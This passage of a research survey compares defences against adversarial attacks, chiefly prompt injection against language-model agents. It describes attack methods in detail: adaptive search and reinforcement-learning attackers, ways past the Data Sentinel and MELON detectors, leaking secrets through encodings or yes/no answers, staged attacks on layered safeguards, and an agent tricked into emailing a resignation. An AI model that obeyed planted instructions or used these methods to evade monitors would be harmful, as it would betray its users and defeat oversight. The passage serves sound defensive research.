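The proof works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. A change of length d then lowers the probability of class A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) - d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With d = 0.4, that is Φ(1.28 - 0.8), or about 0.68, so A still wins, and the two classes tie at d = 0.64.

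No later attack can break this certificate, even if the attacker knows the method, the weights and the value of σ. The proof covers every change within the radius and holds for any underlying classifier. Attacks that average over a defence's random choices broke the image-resizing defence, but against smoothing they can only find errors outside the radius.

However, the certificate guarantees only that the class won't change, which doesn't help if the class was wrong to begin with. It also covers only changes of limited length, so a large sticker, a rotated picture or a reworded prompt can fall outside it. The distance it covers is also smaller than it looks. If an attacker spreads a total distance of 0.64 equally over the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 picture, each number can change by less than half of one brightness level out of 255, while the budgets in the table allow four or eight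 levels.

The system also has to estimate pA from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. That certifies a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Raising the radius to 1.9 takes 100,000 copies, even if all of them are classified as A. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of images stay correctly classified within a distance of 0.5.

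### Limiting what a software agent can do

Neither method transfers easily to a language-model agent that reads emails and web pages and then acts for its user. The main danger to such an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. No one has a useful measure of how far a harmless email is from a malicious one, so a certificate based on distance would mean little.

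*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that controls what untrusted text, such as emails and documents, can affect. It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request, but never the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts items such as a date or an address. This second model has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.

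Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a report. The first model writes a program with those steps. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the program was complete before either model read the notes. The attacker could still replace Bob's address with another one. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before every action. A rule might forbid sending a confidential report to an address taken from an untrusted document unless the user agrees.

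None of this requires the system to recognise an attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Some tasks can't be done this way. If the user says "do whatever the email asks", for example, the first model cannot write the program without reading the email.

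The guarantee also depends on the rules. Rules that are too loose permit harmful actions, while overly strict ones make users approve so many actions that they may stop reading the requests. CaMeL also doesn't check whether the text is true, so an attacker who rewrites the meeting notes can still make the agent produce a false summary. The case for steering is still strong here, because the agent can ignore the injected instruction and finish the job, whereas a detector that blocked the notes would have left the user without a report.

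### What an alarm costs

Attacks are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are real. To make half of them real, the defender would have to lower the false-positive rate to about 0.0095%, or one harmless request in 10,500, without missing any more attacks.

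How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service only declines to answer, it inconveniences one user in a thousand, and Anthropic's newer detector refuses about half that share of real traffic. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from the million requests takes 91 hours. If the service closes an account after every alarm, it punishes more than ten innocent users for each attacker. Repeated alarms are better evidence than a single one. If false alarms were independent, about one in a million pairs of harmless requests would set off two alarms. But they are not independent, because a chemistry teacher who sets off one alarm is likely to set off another.

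False alarms add up quickly in a system that acts continuously. At the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, a car that checks its camera ten times a second would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The defender can wait for several suspicious images in a row before responding, but the car keeps using those images to drive in the meantime.

An attacker can also trigger the detector on purpose. In the running example, the detector flags scores between -0.2 and 0.2, which raises the budget needed to flip the class undetected from 0.083 to about 0.117. But an attacker who only wants the system to refuse has to lower the score from 0.5 to 0.2, which takes a budget of 0.05. That is less than the attacker needed to flip the class when there was no detector.

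Someone could exploit this by putting a suspicious pattern on a road sign to make cars stop, or by sending an office assistant an email worded like an attack so that it refuses to process the inbox. An attacker might also exploit detectors that compare queries across users, as *Blacklight* does, by submitting many copies of a popular picture so that the detector flags the next person who innocently sends it. A defender can reduce the damage by blocking only the suspicious item, if the system can carry on safely without it.

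### Agents that make one decision after another

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions affect what it sees next, so refusing once may leave it in a worse position for the following decision. Some agents use detection to choose an action instead. Lee and colleagues studied one that moves across a 21-by-21 grid towards a goal in the centre. Their attack replaces the agent's observed position with its mirror image, so an agent to the left of the goal acts as if it were on the right and moves further away.

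The agent has two sub-policies, each a rule for choosing moves, and a master policy that selects one. The master compares the rewards the agent receives with those each sub-policy should earn. When an attack makes the rewards fall short, the master switches to the other sub-policy, which has learned during earlier attacks to move in the opposite direction. During attacks, the agent mostly kept its normal rewards, while an agent with a single policy did badly.

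This is a small demonstration. The master sometimes chose the wrong sub-policy for a while, and rewards fell when the attack switched on or off more often than every 250 steps. The agent could recover because a mirror image still contains the agent's true position. If the attack had replaced the position with random numbers, no sub-policy could have compensated. The attacker also did not tamper with the rewards or try to avoid detection.

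Other designs combine detection and steering differently. Lee and colleagues describe a method from 2017 that predicts each new image from the previous ones and substitutes the prediction if it detects an attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several more, including a safety shield that learns from an adversary trained to cause accidents. The shield steps in when the estimated danger of an action passes a threshold, whether the danger comes from an attack or from bad luck. The survey also describes a detector that looks for unusual sequences of actions. It can miss infrequent attacks, and it may raise many false alarms in short tasks because it has few actions to judge.

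All the detectors here need the attack to leave some statistical trace. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can avoid leaving one. In its example, a task starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise. The agent sees the state and must choose the matching action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes the agent choose wrongly every time, but the agent then sees state 1 twice as often as it should, and after a few dozen rounds it can tell something is wrong.

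A more careful attacker always lies in state 1 but only half the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 1 only when the attacker lies in state 2, which happens in half of the two-thirds of rounds spent in that state, or one-third of all rounds. The agent would see state 1 equally often without an attack, so a detector that uses only the agent's observations can do no better than guessing. The agent gets a true report in only a third of the rounds. Its expected reward falls from 1 to 1/6 (the two states carry different rewards), compared with 0 under the cruder attack.

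For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attackers to minimise the agent's reward subject to

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ κ.

P is the distribution of everything the agent sees and does over a whole run without an attack, and Q is the same distribution under attack. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily an observer can tell the two apart, and is zero when they are identical. The limit κ sets how much evidence the attacker is willing to leave. During training, the penalty for exceeding the limit rises when the divergence exceeds κ and falls when it is below it.

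The researchers tested these attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, against a detector set to a false-positive rate of 3%. The detector caught two older kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks could spot the older attacks but could not reliably tell illusory attacks from normal runs.

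In the same experiments, randomised smoothing improved the agents' performance under attack by 61% on average when the attacker had a small budget, but by only 15% when the budget was four times as large. Adversarial training beforehand improved it by 10% and 8% respectively. So the defences that changed the decision helped little against large changes to what the agents saw, and the detector helped only if the attacker did not take it into account. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest protecting the sensors and the connections that carry their readings, so that an attacker cannot alter what the agent sees. Their attacker was strong, with access to the rules by which the simulated world changes, and the results may not carry over to a real machine.

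There are also mathematical reasons to expect observation attacks to be difficult to defend against. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The size of this problem grows only polynomially with the size of the original task, so the attacker can find the best attack efficiently. For example, if the original task has 10 states, 10 possible observations, 4 actions and 2 rewards, the attacker's problem has at most 1,310 states.

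The defender can prepare for this by choosing the policy that does best against its own worst attacker. Such a policy has a guaranteed minimum reward, and an attacker gains nothing by designing a new attack after seeing it. But McMahan and colleagues prove that finding this policy, even approximately, is NP-hard if the attacker can change observations. Without observation attacks, a defender can efficiently find the best policy among those that depend only on the current state. The argument for steering therefore holds in principle for a fixed policy, but the defender may be unable to compute that policy under observation attacks, where it matters most.

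There is much less evidence from real machines than the examples about cars suggest. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) found only one defence tested with driving in mind, and the test was a toy navigation task. The survey also points out that a defence for a car must work with the car's existing sensors and must not slow its reactions. Adversarial training meets the second condition because its extra computation happens during training. Smoothing might slow the car's reactions if the car has to classify thousands of noisy copies of an input before steering.

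### When refusing is enough

Supporters of detection can reply that many systems do have a safe way to abstain. A chatbot doesn't need to find a correct answer to a request for a nerve agent, because it can refuse. A program that reads medical scans can pass a doubtful one to a doctor, and a bank can hold a payment until the customer confirms it. Abstaining in such cases causes delay or inconvenience, which may be worth accepting to avoid a serious error.

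Refusing to answer some inputs can also allow guarantees that are impossible for a system that must answer everything. Suppose a classifier has to learn a rule that every number above some threshold is positive. The highest negative number in its training examples is 0.48 and the lowest positive one is 0.51, so the true threshold could be anywhere between them. A classifier that must always answer has to pick a threshold, such as 0.495. If the true threshold is 0.485, an attacker who can send any number will keep sending 0.49, and the classifier will be wrong every time. A classifier that abstains between 0.48 and 0.51 is never wrong. If ordinary inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, it refuses 3% of them.

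Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to much richer sets of rules in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their attacker has no perturbation budget and may send any inputs. The learner sees the test inputs without their correct classes and may abstain on some of them. With enough data, it makes few errors on the inputs it accepts and refuses few ordinary ones. This guarantee has no maximum distance, unlike certificates such as the one from randomised smoothing. For small changes, refusing helps less, by at most the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem.

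The guarantee limits how many ordinary inputs the learner refuses, but not how many of the attacker's. An attacker who controls everything a camera sees could make the system refuse every image. A bank can tolerate that, because the payments wait until someone checks them. A car needs a fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over using its radar, and that fallback has to work while the attack continues. The defender then has to make only this simpler decision robust, which may be much easier if the attacker can't interfere with the radar.

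## Which defences hold against the same adapting attacker

The evidence so far comes from separate tests. Researchers broke image defences with attacks designed for each one, paid testers attacked Anthropic's classifiers, and newly trained opponents beat Go programs. These results can't show whether detectors resist attacks better than other defences, because the attackers differed in skill, time and access.

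### What a fair comparison needs

The attacker should have the same method, knowledge, budget and goal against every defence. Using the same method means running the same search, which adapts to each defence. Sending every defence the same prompts would be a static evaluation.

The defences should also protect the same model, because a weak defence could easily look better than a strong one if its model was harder to attack in the first place. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted a plain malicious instruction in passages that several models had to read, with no added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instruction 31% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 83%.

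The number of attempts matters just as much. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one try, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks over several rounds and changes its approach after each response. The success rate in the first round was only 0 to 1%, so a tester who stopped there would have found almost nothing wrong.

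An attack should count as a success only if it gets past every layer and achieves its goal. A prompt so heavily disguised that the detector misses it is harmless if the model can't understand it either. The tester also has to measure how many ordinary tasks the system still completes.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models, six with detection and six without. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. The paper is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference.

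Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, tries them on the defended system, scores the responses, keeps the best prompts and revises them. They used four versions:

- The gradient attack estimates which changes of wording would help most. They used it on only one defence, because it is unreliable on text.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model gets five tries at each case and receives a score after each one. Training then adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well.
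- In the search attack, one language model rewrites the most promising earlier prompts and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the six defences without detection rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a protective prompt found by optimisation. The reinforcement learning attack beat it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%.

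The other three defences without detection retrain the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare these methods to training an image classifier on a fixed set of attacks, which also fails, unlike adversarial training that searches for new attacks during training.

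The detectors also failed. Four use a separate model to check text for attacks, and the search attack beat them in 71% to 94% of cases when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the key. The reinforcement-learning attacker found wording that passed this check and still switched the protected model to a different task. The protected model then did that task about as accurately as an undefended model.

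MELON, the other secret-knowledge defence, runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker knew the design, the success rate rose to 95%, because the attacker could word the planted instruction to apply only in the first run.

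### Did the detectors do better?

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking all twelve defences by these figures, because they used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences. But they ran the search attack on seven of the defences under nearly equal conditions, using the same 80 AgentDojo cases, four models and 800-query limit. The table averages their figures over the four models, one of which is MetaSecAlign. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

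| Added defence | Detects attacks? | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 69% | 18% | 93% |
| Spotlighting | No | 65% | 14% | 86% |
| Prompt sandwiching | No | 70% | 13% | 91% |
| Protect AI | Yes | 36% | 13% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Yes | 40% | 0.3% | 61% |
| PromptGuard | Yes | 69% | 16% | 91% |
| Model Armor | Yes | 57% | 16% | 78% |
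| MELON | Yes | 60% | 6% | 85% |

The search attack succeeds least often against PIGuard, but PIGuard also stops the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. A filter that refused 41% of tasks at random, whether or not anyone was attacking, would reduce completion from 69% to 40%, as PIGuard did, and attack success from 93% to about 54%. Attack success against PIGuard was higher than that. Model Armor and MELON also did no better than random refusal would have done with the same loss of completed tasks, and PromptGuard changed both completion and attack success very little. This comparison is rough, because the completion rates cover the whole benchmark and the attacks cover only part of it.

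The detectors did better at raising the number of queries the attacker needed. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took 13 queries with no added defence and 14 with either of the prompting defences. The typical number ranged from 20 to 46 across the five detectors. The attacker could keep querying after each alarm, and against the four separate detectors it also received the detector's confidence score. If the service had closed an account after every alarm, as the defences that track queries do, those extra queries might have been harder to make, but the experiment didn't test this.

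### Human attackers

The competition set 40 challenges, and participants beat all of them. People and the search attack both attempted 29 cases. At least one person succeeded in each case, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search attack. Of the three participants who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

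The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. MELON lowered it from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But PromptGuard seemed to raise it from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a filter is unlikely to help the attacker that much. The scoring rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which would raise the rate.

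Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most cases. Their result therefore applies to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, and provides little evidence about those that limit what such text can affect.

### Two more comparisons from 2026

Geng and colleagues tested eight defences with another adaptive attacker. It rewrites a planted instruction using ten strategies, then makes it less conspicuous if the defence blocks it, or more forceful if the model ignores it. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. The "plain instruction" is the attacker's request with no disguise.

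| Defence | When it works, the system | Score on ordinary tasks | Plain instruction succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no defence) | 74% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Continues the task | 74% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | Continues the task | 58% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | Continues the task | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Continues the task | 74% | 50% | 92% |
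| DataSentinel | Refuses | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | Refuses | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | Refuses | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | Refuses | 72% | 27% | 79% |

Neither defences with detectors nor those without were clearly ahead. Attention Tracker almost eliminated successful attacks, but only by rejecting most of the harmless material too. Among the others, SecAlign++, which retrains the model and has no detector, had the best result. DataSentinel provided some protection here, since refusing tasks at random, with the same loss of harmless ones, would have left the attacker with a success rate of about 74%.

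*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, then changed the ranking with a stronger attacker. It used reinforcement learning against Meta-SecAlign-8B, on which the earlier adaptive attack had also averaged 21% success. Standard reinforcement learning did worse, at 5%, because the attacker had little to learn from when nearly every attempt failed.

The standard method compares each attempt with the average of its group. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets a weight of (1 - 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and each failure gets -0.33. The nine failures together count as much as the success, although the attacker learns much less from them about what works. Yin and colleagues multiplied the weight of rare successes by up to about five. They also rewarded the attacker for varying its prompts whenever its output became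 too repetitive.

With both changes, a single prompt succeeded 87% of the time, and at least one of ten prompts succeeded in nearly every case. The attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets. Someone who tested the model with standard reinforcement learning could have called the test adaptive, reported a 5% success rate and badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

Yin and colleagues attacked four defences without a blocking filter and three detectors, all protecting the same small model. None of the seven resisted the attack without hurting ordinary performance. The ones that resisted better also blocked more harmless text.

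### A filter that compares strings

One kind of detector appeared to do much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The authors come from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The paper recommends the company's product and doesn't mention peer review.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, such as a database access code, and told it to keep them. Another copy of the model tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and building on the five that leaked the most. An answer scored 0.30 for each secret it revealed, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the chatbot's instructions. They considered a defence broken at 0.90, which normally meant all three secrets appeared in one answer.

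After 25 rounds, none of the defences had reached that score. With more time, five of them did:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's input as data | 84 |
| Ranking the instructions above the user's input | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |

By this measure, nothing leaked through the output filter, whether it was used alone or with all the other defences. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the instructions, and no prompt can change that rule. The researchers ran both versions three times each, with 5,000 attacks per run. That comes to 30,000 attacks, although they report 15,000.

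The filter and the scoring look for nearly the same thing, so if the model writes a secret backwards, the filter lets it through and the scoring doesn't count it as a leak. The attacker also chose which prompts to develop by their leak scores, which were all zero with the filter in place. It therefore had no partial successes to build on and nothing to steer it towards an encoding that would get past the filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss encoded and reworded secrets.

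A secret can also leak without appearing in the output in any form. A code of 16 hexadecimal characters contains 64 bits, so 64 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal it. Deep and colleagues found that some attacks on the other defences got information indirectly, from changes in what the model refused to answer. A filter that searches for the code would not detect such leaks. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping the secret out of the prompt, which would prevent them.

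The result is still useful where the defender knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password or a customer's account number, because a program can check for a fixed string. Dangerous advice can't be checked for this way, because it can take countless forms and some of the same sentences may be harmless in another context. Detecting harm in general therefore requires judgement, which an attacker can try to manipulate.

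False information is even harder to defend against. Geng and colleagues planted wrong facts in documents that a model used to answer questions, so the planted text did not have to contain an instruction. Attacks succeeded 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard. Attention Tracker again stopped nearly all of them, but the model completed no ordinary tasks on these questions when using it.

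### When several layers fail together

If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. But if half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, 2.5% get past both. Two detectors trained on similar examples are likely to miss some of the same attacks, and an attacker who knows about both detectors will look for prompts that both miss.

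Even if the layers fail independently, a persistent attacker can still get through. With a 0.25% chance per attempt, someone who makes 800 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The second layer raises the average number of attempts needed from 20 to 400, which helps substantially if the defender notices the failed attempts and responds, but much less if the attacker can keep trying.

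The attacker may also need fewer than 400 attempts. *STACK* (2025) describes a staged attack that defeats a pipeline of safeguards one component at a time. In the example, beating the two detectors separately takes about 20 attempts each, or about 40 in total, if the attacker can tell which detector raised the alarm and can combine the two solutions. A defender can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer responded.

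Nasr and colleagues ran the same detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and on MetaSecAlign, a version of that model retrained to resist attacks. Their figures show some of the benefit of layering defences.

| Detector | Success on Llama | Success on MetaSecAlign | Typical queries on Llama | Typical queries on MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
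| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

The typical figure is the median number of queries among successful attacks. Retraining the model slowed attacks with every detector, but clearly lowered their success rate only with MELON. Nasr and colleagues also report getting past combinations of several guardrails.

Combining defences looks more effective in the study by Deep and colleagues. When they combined all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A complete secret would have scored 0.30, so none leaked in full. The paper describes output filtering as the only defence that held, which is true if every copied phrase counts as a leak. If only complete secrets count, the combination without the filter also held in a single run, although most of the defences in it had failed when used alone.

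Varied layers of defence should work better than similar ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a combination of detectors using different kinds of evidence is harder to evade than a single stronger detector. It suggests using evidence that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested variety as a defence by having several models vote on the quality of other models' answers, while an attacker tried to cause a false verdict. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models.

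The standard argument for voting requires each member to be right more than half the time and to err independently. If errors are independent, an attack that fools each of seven models 30% of the time fools a majority 13% of the time, but one that fools each model 60% of the time fools a majority 71% of the time, in which case voting makes things worse. Maloyan found that up to 62.6% of attacks built for one open model also worked on another, which suggests that the errors were far from independent. Gemma 3 4B was also wrong too often to meet the first condition, and Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of the other models. Maloyan also reports in the thesis that layered defences lowered attack success from 90% to between 15% and 25%. These results come from his tests of his own methods.

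### What would settle the question

Fixed detectors have been no safer than other fixed defences against the same adapting attacker. The detectors that stopped the most attacks also blocked the most legitimate work, except for a filter that was given the exact strings to look for. These results fit Tramèr's argument that detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them, although his theorem doesn't cover prompts.

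But nobody updated a detector during these tests, and the case for detection depends on updating. A better experiment would run for many rounds and give several defenders the same model and tasks. One would keep its detector fixed, and another would revise its own after each round. A third would retrain the protected model on the attacks discovered, without a detector, and a fourth would limit the agent's permissions. In every round the attacker would get the same number of queries and learn how the current defence works. The defenders would get the same time, computing power and reports of successful attacks, because an advantage in any of these could decide the result.

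The experiment should also run once with unlimited accounts and once with accounts that close after repeated alarms. The researchers would record successful attacks, completed tasks, false alarms and the attacker's effort in each round. If the case for detection is right, the effort needed to attack the revised detector should rise each round, and rise faster than the effort needed to attack the retrained model, without a growing loss of ordinary work. If new attacks take no more effort after each revision, updating the detector only counters the previous attacks. If the advantage appears only when accounts close, it comes from limiting the attacker's attempts, which a defender could combine with any of the other defences.

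## Does updating have to cost control over the decision?

According to the argument for detection, a defender can revise an alarm quickly, but an alarm can only block an input, so the defender gains speed by giving up control over what the system does. The strict version of this claim is that no defence can both produce a correct action under attack and be revised repeatedly while in use. The weaker version is that a defence can do both, but revisions take longer or do more damage when the defence also determines the action.

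KataGo is a counterexample to the strict claim that a defence can't be updated without giving up control over the decision. Its developer retrained the program after attacks, and it went on choosing moves. But each revision took months and new adversaries still won, so the example doesn't refute the weaker claim that updating is slow and costly for a defence that keeps control. How slow and costly depends on the task and the developer's tools.

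### What an update involves

Suppose attackers discover they can make an email assistant forward private messages by hiding an instruction in an email it reads. The defender can update a separate detector or the model itself.

| Step | Separate detector | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Attacks and harmless emails, labelled as one or the other | The same emails, each with the right action for the assistant to take |
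| Training | A small classifier | The full model, or a part added to it |
| Tests | Missed attacks and false alarms | Attack success, and the quality of all the model's ordinary work |
| Release | Replace the detector and keep the model | Replace the model and refit any detector that reads its internal activity |

The difference in data comes from the task. Someone labelling an email as an attack only has to recognise it, but training the model also requires knowing what the assistant should have done. That is easy if the user asked for a summary, because the assistant should ignore the hidden instruction and write the summary. It is much harder to know what a car should do when someone has altered its camera images.

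The other differences depend more on how developers build their systems, because a defender can often change a system's behaviour without retraining it. For example, a defender could add a rule that makes the assistant ask the user before it writes to an unfamiliar address. This takes minutes, and the rule does not need to recognise attacks.

Changing the model's instructions is just as quick. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told Google's Gemini 2.0 model not to reveal private information. In a calendar task, the warning cut an adaptive attack's success rate from 100% to 10.8%. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust, and the warning can prevent that too. A quick change to a system's behaviour may therefore make the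 system less useful, even if it never refuses an input outright.

### How long a break stays open

The faster a defender releases updates, the smaller the share of time the system is vulnerable. Suppose attackers need F days to find a way past each new version of a defence, and the defender then needs P days to release a version that stops them. Each cycle lasts F + P days, and the system is vulnerable for P of them, or P/(F + P) of the time.

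| Days to find a break (F) | Days to close it (P) | Share of time vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 6% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 30 | 97% |

These numbers are hypothetical. The share depends only on the ratio of F to P. A model that takes 30 days to repair is vulnerable no more often than a detector that takes two days, if attackers need 15 times as long to break the model. If attackers need only a day, the defender would have to release each repair within about 1.6 hours to keep the share at 6%.

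P starts when the attack first works, so it includes the time the defender takes to notice. If F is 30 days, the defender notices the break after 20 days, and the repair takes two more, the system is vulnerable for 22 days out of 52, or 42% of the time. Better monitoring shortens the time to notice, whether the defender then repairs a detector or a model.

The calculation treats every vulnerable day as equally harmful, although one success on the first day may do irreversible damage. It also assumes that F stays the same from one version to the next, that repairs don't reopen old weaknesses, and that attackers look for a new break only after the defender has closed the last one. An attacker who already has a second break can use it on the day the first stops working.

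A defender can also combine the two kinds of update. A new detector might block the attack from day 2 while the developer retrains the model, which takes until day 30. The defender loses some control over the decision for those 28 days, because the system refuses some inputs it could have handled, but regains it when the retrained model takes over.

### Hardening agents that are already in use

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how the company hardened Gemini between versions 2.0 and 2.5. The attacker tried to make the model send out private information, such as a passport number, by planting an instruction in text the model would read. Building a highly successful instruction against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

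The developers generated a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools and handled invented private data. Automated attacks then produced many thousands of planted instructions that the model obeyed. To get a correct response to each attack, the developers ran the model again with the warning in place, and used a classifier to remove any response that still obeyed the attacker. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the correct responses in advance.

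Updating a model is harder than updating an alarm because of the training data it needs, and a quick defence and a detector thus supplied that data. The correct responses came from the model itself, so they were close to its usual way of answering, and training on them was less likely to harm its performance on ordinary tasks.

The table gives the success rates of three adaptive attacks, with no defence outside the model. TAP and Actor Critic generate instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for random-looking strings. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

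| Task | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. It fell further, from 92% to 18%, on a set of 1,799 prompts built to beat Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only those. TAP still nearly always succeeded in the calendar task, and the update did not make its attack harder to find, since building the instruction took 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 for the older model.

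The developers report no noticeable loss of ordinary performance, and the Flash version of Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard. But Gemini 2.5 differs from the older model in more than its security training, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of that training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability reduced the improvement against attacks in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar task to 6.2%. Most of that protection came from the warning, which on its own had reduced the rate to 10.8% on the older model.

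OpenAI runs a similar cycle on the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses before outsiders use them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports a demonstration in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. ITPro reports that OpenAI trains updated agents on each newly discovered attack, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.

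OpenAI has pursued both retraining and detection. TechInformed describes an Atlas update that combined a retrained model with tighter safeguards around it. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that the company was also building systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

The Atlas reports are good evidence that a developer can keep retraining an agent after release, but they don't measure how much each round helps. Cross (2026) later reported second-hand, in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, that OpenAI gave this score for one of its models, but a single score can't show how much repeated training improved it.

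### Defences that compute their response after the input arrives

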